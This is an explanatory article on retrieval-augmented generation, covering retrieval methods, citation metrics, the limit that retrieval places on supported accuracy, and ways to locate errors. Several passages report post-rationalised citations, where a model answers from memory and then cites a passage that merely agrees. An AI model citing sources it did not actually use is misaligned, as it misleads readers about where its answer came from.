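# How retrieval limits what a retrieval-augmented language model can support and cite

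## How retrieval-augmented generation works, and what a supported answer is

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique for answering questions with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write new text. Before the model answers, the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model a few passages from them along with the question. The model can then use material that its training didn't cover, such as a company's internal files or last week's news, and cite the passages so that readers can check the answer. If the passage that contains the answer is not among those retrieved, the model may still be right, but nothing it was given supports its answer.

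The collection is called the corpus, and its pieces are called passages (or chunks). The retriever searches the corpus, and the generator, the language model, writes the answer. The passages that reach the generator are its context. The generator's parametric memory is what it learned in training, stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### From a question to a cited answer

A hypothetical ferry company runs its help page on such a system. The corpus holds timetables, notices and the conditions of carriage. A passenger asks, "How long do I have to claim a refund for a cancelled sailing?"

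Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts every document into passages and builds an index of them. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) used passages of 100 words, because short passages are easier for people to check and more of them fit into the model's input. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the documentation of a commercial search service, gives a default passage size of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbouring passages.

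There are two common ways to match the question to the passages. BM25, the older one, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a correction for length keeps long passages from scoring higher just because they contain more words. BM25 is good at finding exact strings. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives the example of a user searching a support database for "Error code TS-999". BM25 looks for that exact string, while a search by meaning may return pages about error codes in general.

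BM25 does badly on the ferry question, though, because the clause that answers it doesn't contain "refund", "cancelled" or "sailing": "Where the carrier withdraws a departure, passengers may request reimbursement within 60 days of the scheduled date." Embedding models deal with this problem by turning each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The same kind of model turns the question into a vector, and the retriever takes the passages whose vectors are closest to it. OpenAI illustrates the difference with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 0% on shared words and 65% on similarity of meaning. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on shared words and 28% on similarity of meaning.

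Many systems run both searches and merge the two ranked lists, often by reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a higher score to passages ranked near the top of either list. Another model, called a reranker, may then reorder the results by scoring each passage against the question, but it can't add passages that the searches missed. Reranking a whole corpus would take too long, so the reranker scores only a shortlist. In its own tests, Anthropic passed the top 150 passages through a reranker and kept 20.

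The top k passages go into the prompt, the text that the generator receives. OpenAI's file search tool for developers follows roughly this order. It rewrites the question, splits a complex one into several searches, runs keyword and semantic search, reranks the results, and by default adds at most 20 passages to the prompt.

Finally, the generator writes the answer. In the simplest arrangement, which Gao and colleagues used, the prompt contains an instruction, the numbered passages and the question, and the model puts the numbers of the passages it cites in square brackets after each sentence. The model generates these numbers as it does the rest of the answer, so they can also be wrong. Some providers offer stronger guarantees. In *Citations*, the documentation of a feature for its Claude models, Anthropic guarantees that each citation is a valid pointer to a document the developer supplied.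 This rules out invented sources, but it doesn't ensure that the cited text supports the sentence.

Anyone evaluating such a system also needs the retrieved passages, which do not always come with the answer. According to OpenAI's *File search*, the tool returns the answer with its file citations but includes the search results only if the developer requests them.

### Where the design came from

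Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. People could not easily extend or revise what the language models of the time had stored in their weights, or see where a given output had come from. To address this, the researchers added a second, "non-parametric" memory that people could read and edit, an index of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages of 100 words.

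The original design coupled the retriever and generator more tightly than most later systems do. Lewis and colleagues trained the generator together with the part of the retriever that encodes the question. To find the probability of an answer y to a question x, the system took the top k passages and, for each passage z, multiplied the retriever's weight for the passage, p(z | x), by the generator's probability of the answer given that passage, p(y | x, z). It then added up these products. Most current systems skip the sum and put all the passages into one prompt.

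The 2020 system returned answers without citations. By 2023, commercial products such as Bing Chat and Perplexity were showing references to web pages beside their answers. Gao and colleagues gave two reasons for citing sources. Users can easily verify a claim when they know which passage to open, and a model that has to cite may stay closer to its passages and so invent less. The second reason is a hope about the model's behaviour that needs its own evidence.

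### Four properties of an answer

People who call an answer "grounded" or "accurate" may mean any of four things. The answer may be correct, meaning that it agrees with the facts. It may be faithful to the context, meaning that every claim in it follows from the retrieved passages, whether or not those passages are true. Each claim may be supported by the passage cited for it. Or the model may actually have drawn the claim from that passage, which is a matter of provenance.

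The ferry company example shows how these can differ. Suppose the true limit is 60 days, it was 30 days until last year, and the company pays nothing for late arrivals.

| What happens | Correct | Faithful to the context | Supported by the cited passage | Drawn from the cited passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retriever finds only pages on luggage. The model writes "60 days" from parametric memory and cites a luggage page. | Yes | No | No | No |
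| The corpus still holds last year's conditions. The model reads them, writes "30 days" and cites them. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model takes "60 days" from the current conditions but cites the timetable, which is also in the context. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The current conditions are in the context, but the model writes "60 days" from memory and then cites them because they agree. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
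| The model reads the clause on cancelled sailings and writes that passengers also have 60 days to claim for a late arrival, citing the clause. | No | No | No | Yes |

Only one of the properties implies another. If every claim has a citation and every cited passage supports its claim, the answer is faithful, because the cited passages are part of the context.

The out-of-date corpus in the second row is a common hazard. Lewis and colleagues measured its effect in a test meant to show how easily an operator can update such a system. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked their system who held each one. It named 68% of the 2018 holders correctly with the 2018 index, but only 4% with the 2016 index. Both runs used the same generator, so nearly all of the difference came from the age of the documents. Checking the answers against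 the old passages would not have caught the errors, because an answer that accurately repeats an outdated source is still faithful to it.

The case in the fourth row is the hardest to detect because the output looks exactly like that of a model that did read the passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" from memory. It may then cite a document that names Berlin as the capital, or one about Berlin's nightlife merely because the word "Berlin" occurs there.

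One definition of a faithful citation has three conditions: the cited document is among those retrieved, it supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. Other researchers use "faithfulness" for support alone, so a vendor's "faithfulness score" usually doesn't indicate where a statement came from. The distinction matters in practice because *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) traced between 1.2% and 15.7% of testable claims to parametric memory, depending on the model.

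### What it means for a source to support a sentence

People can disagree about whether a source supports a statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a definition that much of the later work builds on, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s, read as of a time t, meets this definition if the system supplies an identified part P of a corpus along with it, and a generic hearer would affirm, at a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

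A statement has to make sense on its own before anyone can apply the test. "He was 25 years old" does not, so the evaluator first uses the conversation to expand it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." A passage that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release as November 1968 supports this statement without giving his age, because the hearer may do simple arithmetic.

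How much background knowledge the hearer may add is less settled. Rashkin and colleagues describe a passage that lists the running times of three films, and a claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer must already know that these three films are the trilogy, and not every hearer does. The definition also deliberately excludes truth. It covers only what follows according to the source, so the quality of the source has to be measured separately.

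### Citation recall and citation precision

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Gao and colleagues built ALCE, a benchmark that automates the test. It replaces the hearer with a natural language inference model, which is trained to decide whether one text entails another. The benchmark produces two scores.

Citation recall belongs to a sentence. It is 1 if the sentence has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail the sentence. Otherwise it is 0. The score of an answer is the average over its sentences. (Recall@k, which measures a retriever, is a different quantity: the share of the needed passages that appear among the first k results.)

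Citation precision is scored for each citation and is meant to detect citations that add no support. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not entail the sentence by itself and the sentence's other cited passages together do. A citation scores 1 if it is not irrelevant and its sentence has a citation recall of 1. An answer's citation precision is the average score of all its citations.

Suppose that the ferry system retrieves three passages. Passage A is the clause on the 60 days. Passage B states that the carrier pays reimbursements to the card used for the booking. Passage C states that payment follows within ten working days of approval. The generator writes three sentences:

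| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have 60 days from the scheduled date of a cancelled sailing to claim a refund. | A | 1 | A: 1 |
| The money goes back to the card you booked with, within ten working days of approval. | A, B, C | 1 | A: 0, B: 1, C: 1 |
| Season-ticket holders receive double the fare. | B | 0 | B: 0 |

Two of the three sentences are fully supported, so citation recall is 2/3, or 67%. In the second sentence, A does not count because it does not entail the sentence alone, and B and C together entail it without A. Neither B nor C entails the sentence alone, but both count because removing either leaves the sentence unsupported. The citation in the third sentence scores 0 because that sentence is not fully supported. Three of the five citations count, so citation precision is 60%.

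The precision rule is known to miss some partial support. If the second sentence cited B together with a fourth passage that covered both the card and the ten days, the rule would mark B as irrelevant, although B supports half the sentence. Human annotators gave credit for such partial support, which is one reason the automatic verdicts matched theirs less often on precision (77.6%) than on recall (85.1%).

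Neither score measures whether an answer is correct, so reporting only citation scores or only correctness can make a poor system look good. Gao and colleagues tested both on a set of ambiguous factual questions. A ChatGPT model of early 2023 with five passages in its context gave 40.4% of the expected short answers, with a citation recall of 73.6%. Copying the first two sentences of the top passage and citing that passage raised citation recall to 98.7% but lowered the share of expected answers to 18.9%. When the same ChatGPT model wrote answers without any passages and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, the share of expected answers was still 38.3%, but citation recall fell to 26.7%.

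### Sufficient context

All the measures so far require an answer to evaluate. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead examines whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. It defines a question and its context as having sufficient context if and only if some answer exists that is plausible for the question, given the information in the context. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a location for a question about a birthplace.

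The answer must also be definite. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. It is enough if the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. An answer may combine facts, but it may not rely on a guess to connect them. For example, knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York is not enough to answer where Bob was born.

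Entailment, the test behind AIS and ALCE, checks whether the context supports a given answer. Sufficiency requires only that the context support some answer, so context can be sufficient even when that answer is false. For example, last year's ferry conditions, retrieved alone, are sufficient context for the passenger's question, but they give the wrong answer, 30 days. If the retriever returns both the old and the new conditions without dates, the context contradicts itself and is insufficient, but adding the dates makes it sufficient.

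A context that entails a given answer is always sufficient, but a sufficient context may not entail that answer, for instance when the reference answer is wrong or concerns a different person of the same name. Joren and colleagues tested whether entailment could identify sufficient contexts by giving an entailment model the reference answers for 115 hand-labelled pairs of question and context. About 94% of the contexts the model accepted were sufficient, but it accepted only 73% of the sufficient ones. A deployed system has no reference answers, and before the generator has written anything it has no answer of its own to test, but it can still assess whether the context is sufficient.

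## What a missed document rules out, and what it does not

A system cannot give correct, supported answers more often than its retriever finds the evidence, however good its generator is.

### The limit and its proof

Let E be the event that the retrieved passages support the correct answer to a question, and let P(E) be the share of questions for which this happens. E is stricter than sufficient context, because an outdated passage, such as last year's ferry conditions, can be sufficient for a wrong answer. If the system searches several times, E depends on all the passages that reached the generator.

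Take any question that the system answers correctly and with support from the retrieved passages. Those passages support the correct answer, so E holds for that question. The questions answered in this way are therefore all among the questions for which E holds, and their share, the supported accuracy, cannot be larger:

supported accuracy ≤ P(E)

The proof assumes nothing about the generator, so a better model does not change the limit. Changing the limit requires changing what reaches the context, for instance with a different retriever, a larger k or a fuller corpus.

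Accuracy alone has no such limit. If a is the accuracy on questions with the evidence in the context and b the accuracy on questions without it, then

accuracy = P(E)a + (1 − P(E))b

Parametric memory is the main reason b is above zero, but not the only one. The models that Joren and colleagues tested were right on 35–62% of questions without sufficient context. Some of these were yes/no questions, which a model can guess correctly half the time. For others, the context held part of the evidence and the model had to fill in the rest. Accuracy exceeds P(E) whenever the model gets more questions right without the evidence than it gets wrong with it.

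In *MEGAMEM*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the same decomposition to explain why their system did worse as its corpus of company documents grew. Its accuracy fell from 84.0% at 20 million tokens to 73.5% at 250 million. When the researchers gave the generator the reference evidence directly, accuracy was 82.5% at the smaller size and 82.25% at the larger. The generator could use the evidence about equally well at both sizes, so most of the loss came from a fall in P(E).

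### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose users ask a system 1,000 questions. The corpus contains the evidence for 900 of them, and the retriever finds it for 800. The generator answers 720 of these correctly and with support, and gets the other 80 wrong. Of the 200 questions for which the retriever finds no evidence, the generator answers 60 correctly from memory. Accuracy is then 78%, and supported accuracy is 72%, against a limit of 80% set by retrieval.

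Supported accuracy is the product of three rates: the corpus covers 90% of the questions, the retriever finds the evidence for 88.9% of those, and the generator uses that evidence well 90% of the time. The table shows the effect of raising one of these rates to 100% while the other two, and the 30% success rate from memory, stay the same.

| Improvement | Correct and supported | Correct |
|---|---|---|
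| None | 720 | 780 |
| The generator always uses the evidence it has | 800 (+80) | 860 (+80) |
| The retriever finds everything that the corpus contains | 810 (+90) | 840 (+60) |
| The corpus covers every question | 800 (+80) | 833 (+53) |

The improvements rank differently in the two columns. A team that tracks only accuracy would work on the generator first, while a team that needs supported answers would gain most from the retriever. The perfect retriever brings in evidence for 100 more questions, but the model already answered 30 of those correctly from memory. For those 30, better retrieval mostly adds support for answers that were already correct, which does not raise accuracy.

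Real systems show a similar pattern. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the top five passages from each of seven retrievers to the same generator and scored its answers on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need two to four passages. With the weakest retriever, all the needed passages were present for 9.2% of the questions, yet 21.2% of the answers matched the reference exactly. With the strongest, all the needed passages were present for 50.5% of the questions, but 44.1% of the answers matched exactly.

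A straight line through these two points gives a value of about 72% for a and 16% for b. It predicts the accuracy with each of the other five retrievers to within four percentage points. The fit is rough, partly because b is not constant. A retriever that finds two of three needed passages leaves the model less to guess than one that finds none.

### Questions that need several passages

When an answer combines several passages, E requires all of them. Suppose a question needs three, and the retriever finds each one 90% of the time. If the misses are independent, P(E) is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

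Without independence, P(E) can lie anywhere between 70% and 90%. It is 70% when no question lacks more than one passage, because the three 10% miss rates then add up to 30% of questions. It is 90% when all the misses fall on the same 10% of questions. In general, P(E) is at most the lowest of the individual retrieval rates, and at least 100% minus the sum of the miss rates (or zero, if that is negative).

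As a check, the table uses Qiu and colleagues' results for their own retriever to compare its average recall in the top five passages with how often it found all the needed passages.

| Passages needed | Recall@5 | Possible range for finding all | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.0% | 62.0–81.0% | 65.6% | 67.7% |
| 3 | 75.2% | 25.6–75.2% | 42.5% | 41.6% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 0–46.7% | 4.8% | 6.1% |

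The simple product comes close, but this doesn't show that the misses were independent. The retriever works in steps and adds each passage it finds to the next query, so one mistake can lead to another. A version with standard training found a missing passage 67% of the time when its earlier finds were all correct and 28% of the time when they included a wrong one, partly because the searches in the second group were harder. Such clustering of misses raises the chance of finding everything above the product, while unequal difficulty among passages lowers it. The two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

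Recall can therefore seem high even when the limit is very low. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, searched 609 news articles for the answers to 2,255 questions, each annotated with two to four facts from different articles. The top ten passages contained at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions, and all of the facts for 19%.

The researchers point out that the 19% is a limit on supported accuracy only if the answer needs every annotated fact and no other passage could replace one. News articles often repeat each other, so the true P(E) may be higher. In a sample of 50 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 60% correctly when given ten passages for each, although the passages contained all the annotated facts for only 28% of the questions. Memory, guesses and unannotated evidence could each account for part of the difference.

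One result from the same sample seems to break the inequality. With four passages, GPT-5 scored 34% on a measure that required both a correct answer and citations to the annotated evidence, but all the annotated facts were present for only 14% of the questions. The scoring appears to explain this. The model did not have to cite a fact that the retriever missed, because that fact had no line in the context, so an answer could pass with part of its evidence absent. When measured supported accuracy exceeds measured P(E), at least one of the two measurements does not match the quantity defined in the inequality.

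All-or-nothing scoring may be too strict for answers with several parts. An evaluator can instead divide the ideal answer into nuggets, the individual facts that a complete answer should contain. A system cannot support a larger share of the nuggets than it retrieved evidence for. In the 50-question sample, ten passages contained 49.6% of the annotated facts, so a system could support about half of the facts while having complete evidence for little more than a quarter of the questions.

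### The same limit in terms of information

The inequality concerns support, but a missed document also restricts which answers the generator can get right. Suppose two versions of the ferry corpus differ only in the refund clause, which gives 60 days in one and 30 in the other. If the retriever misses the clause and returns the same luggage pages from both, the generator receives identical input and is equally likely to write "60 days". If it is right 80% of the time with the first corpus, it can be right at most 20% of the time with the second.

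Information theory gives the general form. The mutual information I(X; Y) of two quantities measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. Once the question and the generator's weights are fixed, the output depends on the corpus only through the retrieved passages, apart from random choices during generation. This makes a chain: corpus → passages → output. The data-processing inequality states that a later step in such a chain cannot contain more information about the start than an earlier step does:

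I(corpus; output | question, weights) ≤ I(corpus; passages | question, weights)

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the same inequality to prove that a model's output cannot carry more information about the right answer than its input does. The argument applies to a retrieval system only if the passages are the only route from the corpus to the generator. A file attached to the conversation or an earlier answer that quoted the missing document would be another route.

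Fano's inequality turns missing information into a minimum error rate. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, apply it to a different problem, the amount that a model can write in one pass, but it holds here as well. If an answer has m possible values and the system errs at rate e, then the uncertainty H that remains about the answer, in bits, satisfies

H ≤ h(e) + e log₂(m − 1)

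where h(e) is the uncertainty of a yes/no event with probability e. Suppose that 16 refund periods are equally likely, given the question and the weights. That is four bits of uncertainty. If the passages carry no information about the period, e must be at least 15/16, and the system can do no better than guess.

If the retriever finds the clause half the time and nothing useful otherwise, two bits of uncertainty remain on average, and Fano's inequality allows an accuracy of up to 71%. Direct counting gives a tighter limit of 53%, because the model can answer correctly in the half of cases with evidence and has a one-in-16 chance of guessing correctly in the rest. The information form is useful mainly for partial evidence, such as a passage that rules out most of the 16 periods without identifying the right one. E is false in that case, but the passage still improves the odds of a correct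 answer.

### How an answer can match a document that the retriever missed

All of this holds the weights fixed. The weights themselves come from training text, and that text may include the missing document or others that repeat its content. The answer can then agree with the corpus because both go back to the same source. The information available about the correct answer has two parts:

I(answer; weights, passages | question) = I(answer; weights | question) + I(answer; passages | question, weights)

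The first term is what the model contributes from memory, and the second is what retrieval adds. A missed document can reduce the second term to zero without changing the first.

The size of the first term depends on the corpus as much as on the model. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports a test of what the generator could answer with all the passages withheld. It got almost nothing right on BrowseComp+, a benchmark whose questions require retrieval, but 67% right on questions from HotpotQA, which come from Wikipedia. A benchmark built on Wikipedia can therefore make a weak retriever look harmless, and the same system may fail on a company's internal files, which the generator never saw in training. The generator's memory also matches the corpus only as it stood when the training text was collected, so if the ferry company changes its refund period tomorrow, that memory will still contain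 the old one.

A passage can also support an answer without giving the model new information. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) rates retrieved passages by how much they reduce a model's uncertainty about the reference answer, compared with the question alone. If the model already knows the answer, a passage that states it scores close to zero, even though the answer needs that passage as support. A retriever tuned only to raise accuracy could learn to leave such passages out.

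### Citing a document that is not in the context

The ferry system cites a passage by its number in the prompt, and a clause that the retriever missed has no number. A generator that answers "60 days" from memory can leave the sentence uncited or attach another passage's number. It can also write out a reference from memory, such as "Conditions of Carriage, clause 14".

A reference the model remembers from training may be right, since the training text can contain references as well as facts. But the model produces it like any other text, and no one has checked that the document exists or supports the sentence. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citations with and without retrieval, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify, they used a citation score that combines precision and recall.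 The score was 27% when the model cited without retrieval as it wrote, and 77% with retrieval. A larger model may remember more references, but a reader would still have to look each one up, which is itself a retrieval and can also fail.

Some systems write the answer first and add citations afterwards. Whether this changes the limit depends on where they look for sources. Song and colleagues match the finished answer against the passages the generator has already received. This can remove irrelevant sources, and it cut the average number of documents reported with an answer from 5.00 to 2.31. But it can't add a document that the first search missed, so the limit is still P(E).

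Other systems search the corpus again with the draft answer as the query. A draft that reads "You have 60 days from the scheduled date to claim reimbursement" shares far more words with the refund clause than the passenger's question did, so the second search may well find the clause even if the first missed it. Let E₂ be the event that the passages from the second search support the correct answer. If all citations come from that search, supported accuracy is at most P(E₂), by the same proof as before. If citations may come from either search, and no claim needs passages from both, the limit is the probability that at least one search returned passages that support the correct answer.

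The draft also has to be right. In the 1,000-question example, the first search missed the evidence for 100 questions that the corpus could answer. If the model got 30 of these right from memory, even a perfect second search would raise supported accuracy only from 72% to 75%. To gain more, the system has to correct its draft with what it finds. *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes one such method, RARR, which retrieves evidence and revises statements that may lack support. Saxena and colleagues found that retrieval was the main driver of citation quality both when the model cited as it wrote and when the citations came afterwards, as one would expect if the second design has its own retrieval limit.

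A source found after the draft can support an answer, but the model cannot have drawn the original answer from it. Even when a model writes a citation along with the answer, it may not have drawn the answer from the cited source. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) estimates that about one citation in seven is post-rationalised on questions based on Wikipedia, and Wallat and colleagues found up to 57% in their experiment. Some of the 720 supported answers in the example could therefore come from memory too. P(E) limits how many answers have support, and the model may have taken fewer than that from its passages.

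### Faithfulness has no such limit

If a faithful answer is one whose every claim follows from the context, retrieval does not bound faithfulness. A system whose retriever found only luggage pages could tell every passenger that those pages do not cover refunds, and it would be perfectly faithful with a P(E) of zero. A system that accurately repeats last year's conditions is also faithful, even though its answer is wrong. Banerjee and colleagues' claim that answers "cannot be faithful" if even one needed fact is missing holds only if "faithful" also means correct and complete.

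A missed document also does not make a claim false. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates claims that the passages contradict from claims they only fail to support, which may still be true. If a model writes "60 days" from memory when the retrieved page is about luggage, a checker that sees only the context should mark the claim as unsupported, because it has no grounds for calling it an error.

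The effect of a missed document depends on how the operator sets up the system. *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* uses the term "hard grounding" for systems that must support, cite, revise or withhold each claim. If such a system works as intended, it responds to a missed document by answering fewer questions rather than giving unsupported answers. A system without this rule may answer more questions, some of them correctly, but readers can't verify those extra answers from the retrieved passages.

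Refusals can also keep a retrieval problem from showing in an overall score. Banerjee and colleagues asked five models questions about research papers and gave them either the full text of 11 papers or a few retrieved paragraphs. With the retrieved paragraphs, the models refused 24–40% of the questions that the papers answered, compared with 13–18% with the full text. The overall scores still looked tied because a refusal counted as correct on the 24% of questions that the papers did not answer.

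## Measuring the retriever and locating the error

To find which part of the system to repair, a builder needs test questions, a record of the evidence each one requires, and a separate score for the retriever, because a score for the finished answers doesn't show where the error occurred. The builder then runs the generator three times on every question: without context, with the retrieved passages, and with correct passages picked by hand.

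### Marking the evidence

Questions from real users test a retriever better than questions someone writes while looking at a document, because the latter tend to repeat the document's wording, which makes it easy to retrieve. For each question, an annotator lists the nuggets of a complete answer, marks the passages that contain them, and records any nuggets the corpus lacks.

Checking by hand which pages support an answer is slow. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) started from 1,266 difficult web questions with known answers. A language model proposed web pages as evidence for each clue in a question. Fourteen students then highlighted the text that justified each clue and checked that the evidence as a whole answered the question. They spent more than 400 hours on about 1,000 questions, averaging at least 24 minutes each, and 830 passed.

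Searching for the answer string would be faster but would miss some evidence. Some questions ask how many publications a researcher has, and if the answer is 7, the researcher's list of publications supports it without containing the number.

Recall is also hard to measure because it requires the total number of relevant passages, which is rarely known for a large corpus. Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025), in *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?*, compared ways to handle this problem and proposed a simple measure that does not need the total. Marking nuggets also helps, since the evaluator only has to check whether the retrieved passages contain each nugget, however many other passages repeat it.

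The precision of the measurement also depends on the number of questions. If the retriever finds the full evidence for 80% of 200 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so small differences between retrievers may be noise.

### Four measures on one ranking

Retrieval scores depend only on the retrieved passages and the marked evidence, as *RAG-NIMBF* (2026) points out, so a builder can compare retrievers without running the generator.

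Suppose a passenger asks the ferry system how to get a refund for a cancelled sailing. A complete answer has four nuggets: the 60-day limit (A), payment to the booking card (B), payment within ten working days (C) and the address of the claim form (D). Five passages in the corpus are relevant. Two of them give the 60-day limit, and the other three contain one of the remaining nuggets each. The retriever returns this ranking:

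| Rank | Passage | Nugget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditions of carriage | A |
| 2 | Help page on refunds | A again |
| 3 | Payment rules | B |
| 4 | Luggage page | None |
| 5 | Processing times | C |

Recall@5 is 80%, because four of the five relevant passages appear.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) also takes the order into account. Each relevant passage has a gain g of 1, which the formula divides by a number that grows with the rank i:

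DCG@k = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG is this sum divided by the sum for the best possible ranking. Here it is (1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0 + 0.39) / 2.95, or 0.85.

Subtopic recall is the share of nuggets that appear at least once. Three of the four do, so it is 75%.

The fourth measure, α-nDCG, uses the same discount for rank but multiplies the gain for a nugget by (1 − α) once for each earlier passage that contains it. With α at 0.5, the help page's gain is 0.5 before the discount. The score is (1 + 0.32 + 0.50 + 0 + 0.39) / 2.76, or 0.80.

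Now suppose the retriever returns the passage with the claim form in place of the help page:

| Measure | With the repeated passage | With the claim form instead |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@5 | 80% | 80% |
| nDCG@5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Subtopic recall@5 | 75% | 100% |
| α-nDCG@5 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The second ranking supports a complete answer and the first does not, but both have the same recall and nDCG. Only α-nDCG penalises repetition directly, by reducing the credit for the repeated passage. Subtopic recall gives a repeated passage no credit, so repetition lowers the score only when it displaces a passage that covers a new subtopic.

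To estimate P(E), the limit on supported accuracy, a builder should count the questions with a subtopic recall of 100% rather than use the average subtopic recall.

### Three runs of the generator

The next step is to compare the three runs question by question and check whether the retrieved passages contained all the evidence.

| No context | Retrieved passages | Hand-picked passages | Was the evidence retrieved? | Source of the error |
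|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | No | Retriever |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Yes | Generator, which fails to use the evidence when other passages surround it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Yes | Generator, unless the marking is wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No | Retriever and generator |
| Wrong | Wrong | None exist in the corpus | No | Corpus |
| Right | Wrong | Right | No | Retriever, and the passages also displaced a correct answer from memory |
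| Right | Right | Right | No | Retriever, though the answer is correct |

An accuracy score counts the last row as a success, although the answer has no support. In the fourth row, better retrieval alone would not fix the answer.

For the second row, a further test can show what causes the generator's errors. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compares three contexts: the correct document alone, five copies of it, and the original set of five documents. A drop in performance from one copy to five comes from length and repetition, while a drop from five copies to the original set comes from the other documents.

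Software can do some of this sorting. *RAGExplorer* (2026) runs a fixed sequence of checks, retrieval before generation, and assigns each wrong answer to one failure. It attributes an error to the generator missing the evidence only if the context contained all of that evidence. Using one label per error makes errors easy to count but hides cases where both retrieval and generation failed.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a model's memory helps little, and most errors arise before the generator reads the evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when Chen and colleagues gave it the documents marked as evidence. When it had to search for documents, it answered 14.6% correctly with BM25 and 35.4% with a strong embedding model.

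Part of the gap comes from the model, which writes its own search queries. With the same BM25 index, GPT-4.1 found 16% of the evidence documents in about 10 searches per question, while GPT-5 found 62% in about 23. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) attributes missing evidence to the retriever if at least one query included the right entities and specifically targeted the missing fact. Otherwise, it classifies the failure as a search error by the model.

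Banerjee and colleagues found a smaller gap on questions about news articles. Three models answered 44–60% correctly when given ten retrieved passages. When given every article that contained the evidence, mixed with 20 others, they answered 78–86% correctly. The two runs drew on different pools of text, so the gap of 26 to 34 points is only a rough estimate of how much imperfect retrieval lowered accuracy.

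Better retrieval may help a small model only a little. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, first tested models without context to find which questions they could answer from memory. On the questions that a model with 7 billion parameters could not answer, it got 8.0% right with retrieved passages and only 14.6% with a passage known to contain the answer.

That result probably overstates the generator's share of the errors. Pandey chose the correct passages by looking for the answer string, and a passage can contain the string without answering the question. Half of the questions came from a set designed to need more than one passage. The scoring was also strict. A looser match raised the share marked correct from 14.6% to about 21%, though most answers were still wrong.

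In the same experiment, no passage in the corpus contained the answer string for 244 of the 1,000 questions. These were clear corpus failures because no retriever could have found such a passage.

### How well retrieval scores predict answers

Running the generator on every question takes a lot of compute, so builders often compare retrievers by their retrieval scores alone. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) tested how well those scores predict the content of the answers. The study used 15 retrieval stacks, made by running each of five search methods alone and with each of two rerankers. The search methods were BM25, three neural methods and a fusion of those three.

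The questions came from two 2024 tasks of TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations. NeuCLIR has 19 paragraph-long requests for reports, which systems must answer from more than 10 million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. TREC RAG has 55 short questions, such as "why are trade-offs so important to the success of a business?"

Four text pipelines wrote the answers with the same language model and a limit of 50 documents. Two were versions of GPT-Researcher: one searched with only the original question, and the other added two queries of its own. The third, Bullet List, wrote ten queries and extracted facts from the results. The fourth, built with LangGraph, looked for gaps in what it had found and searched again. It ran only on NeuCLIR because of its cost.

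The outcome was nugget coverage, the share of expected nuggets that the answer stated with a citation to a document containing them. The table shows how this coverage correlated with two retrieval scores for the top 20 documents. Relevance nDCG counts documents that human assessors judged relevant, whether or not they contain a nugget.

| Comparison | Retrieval score | One query | Three queries | Bullet List | Iterative |
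|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per question, NeuCLIR | α-nDCG | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Per question, NeuCLIR | Relevance nDCG | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Per question, TREC RAG | α-nDCG | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.32 | – |
| Per question, TREC RAG | Relevance nDCG | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.29 | – |
| Across systems, NeuCLIR | α-nDCG | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
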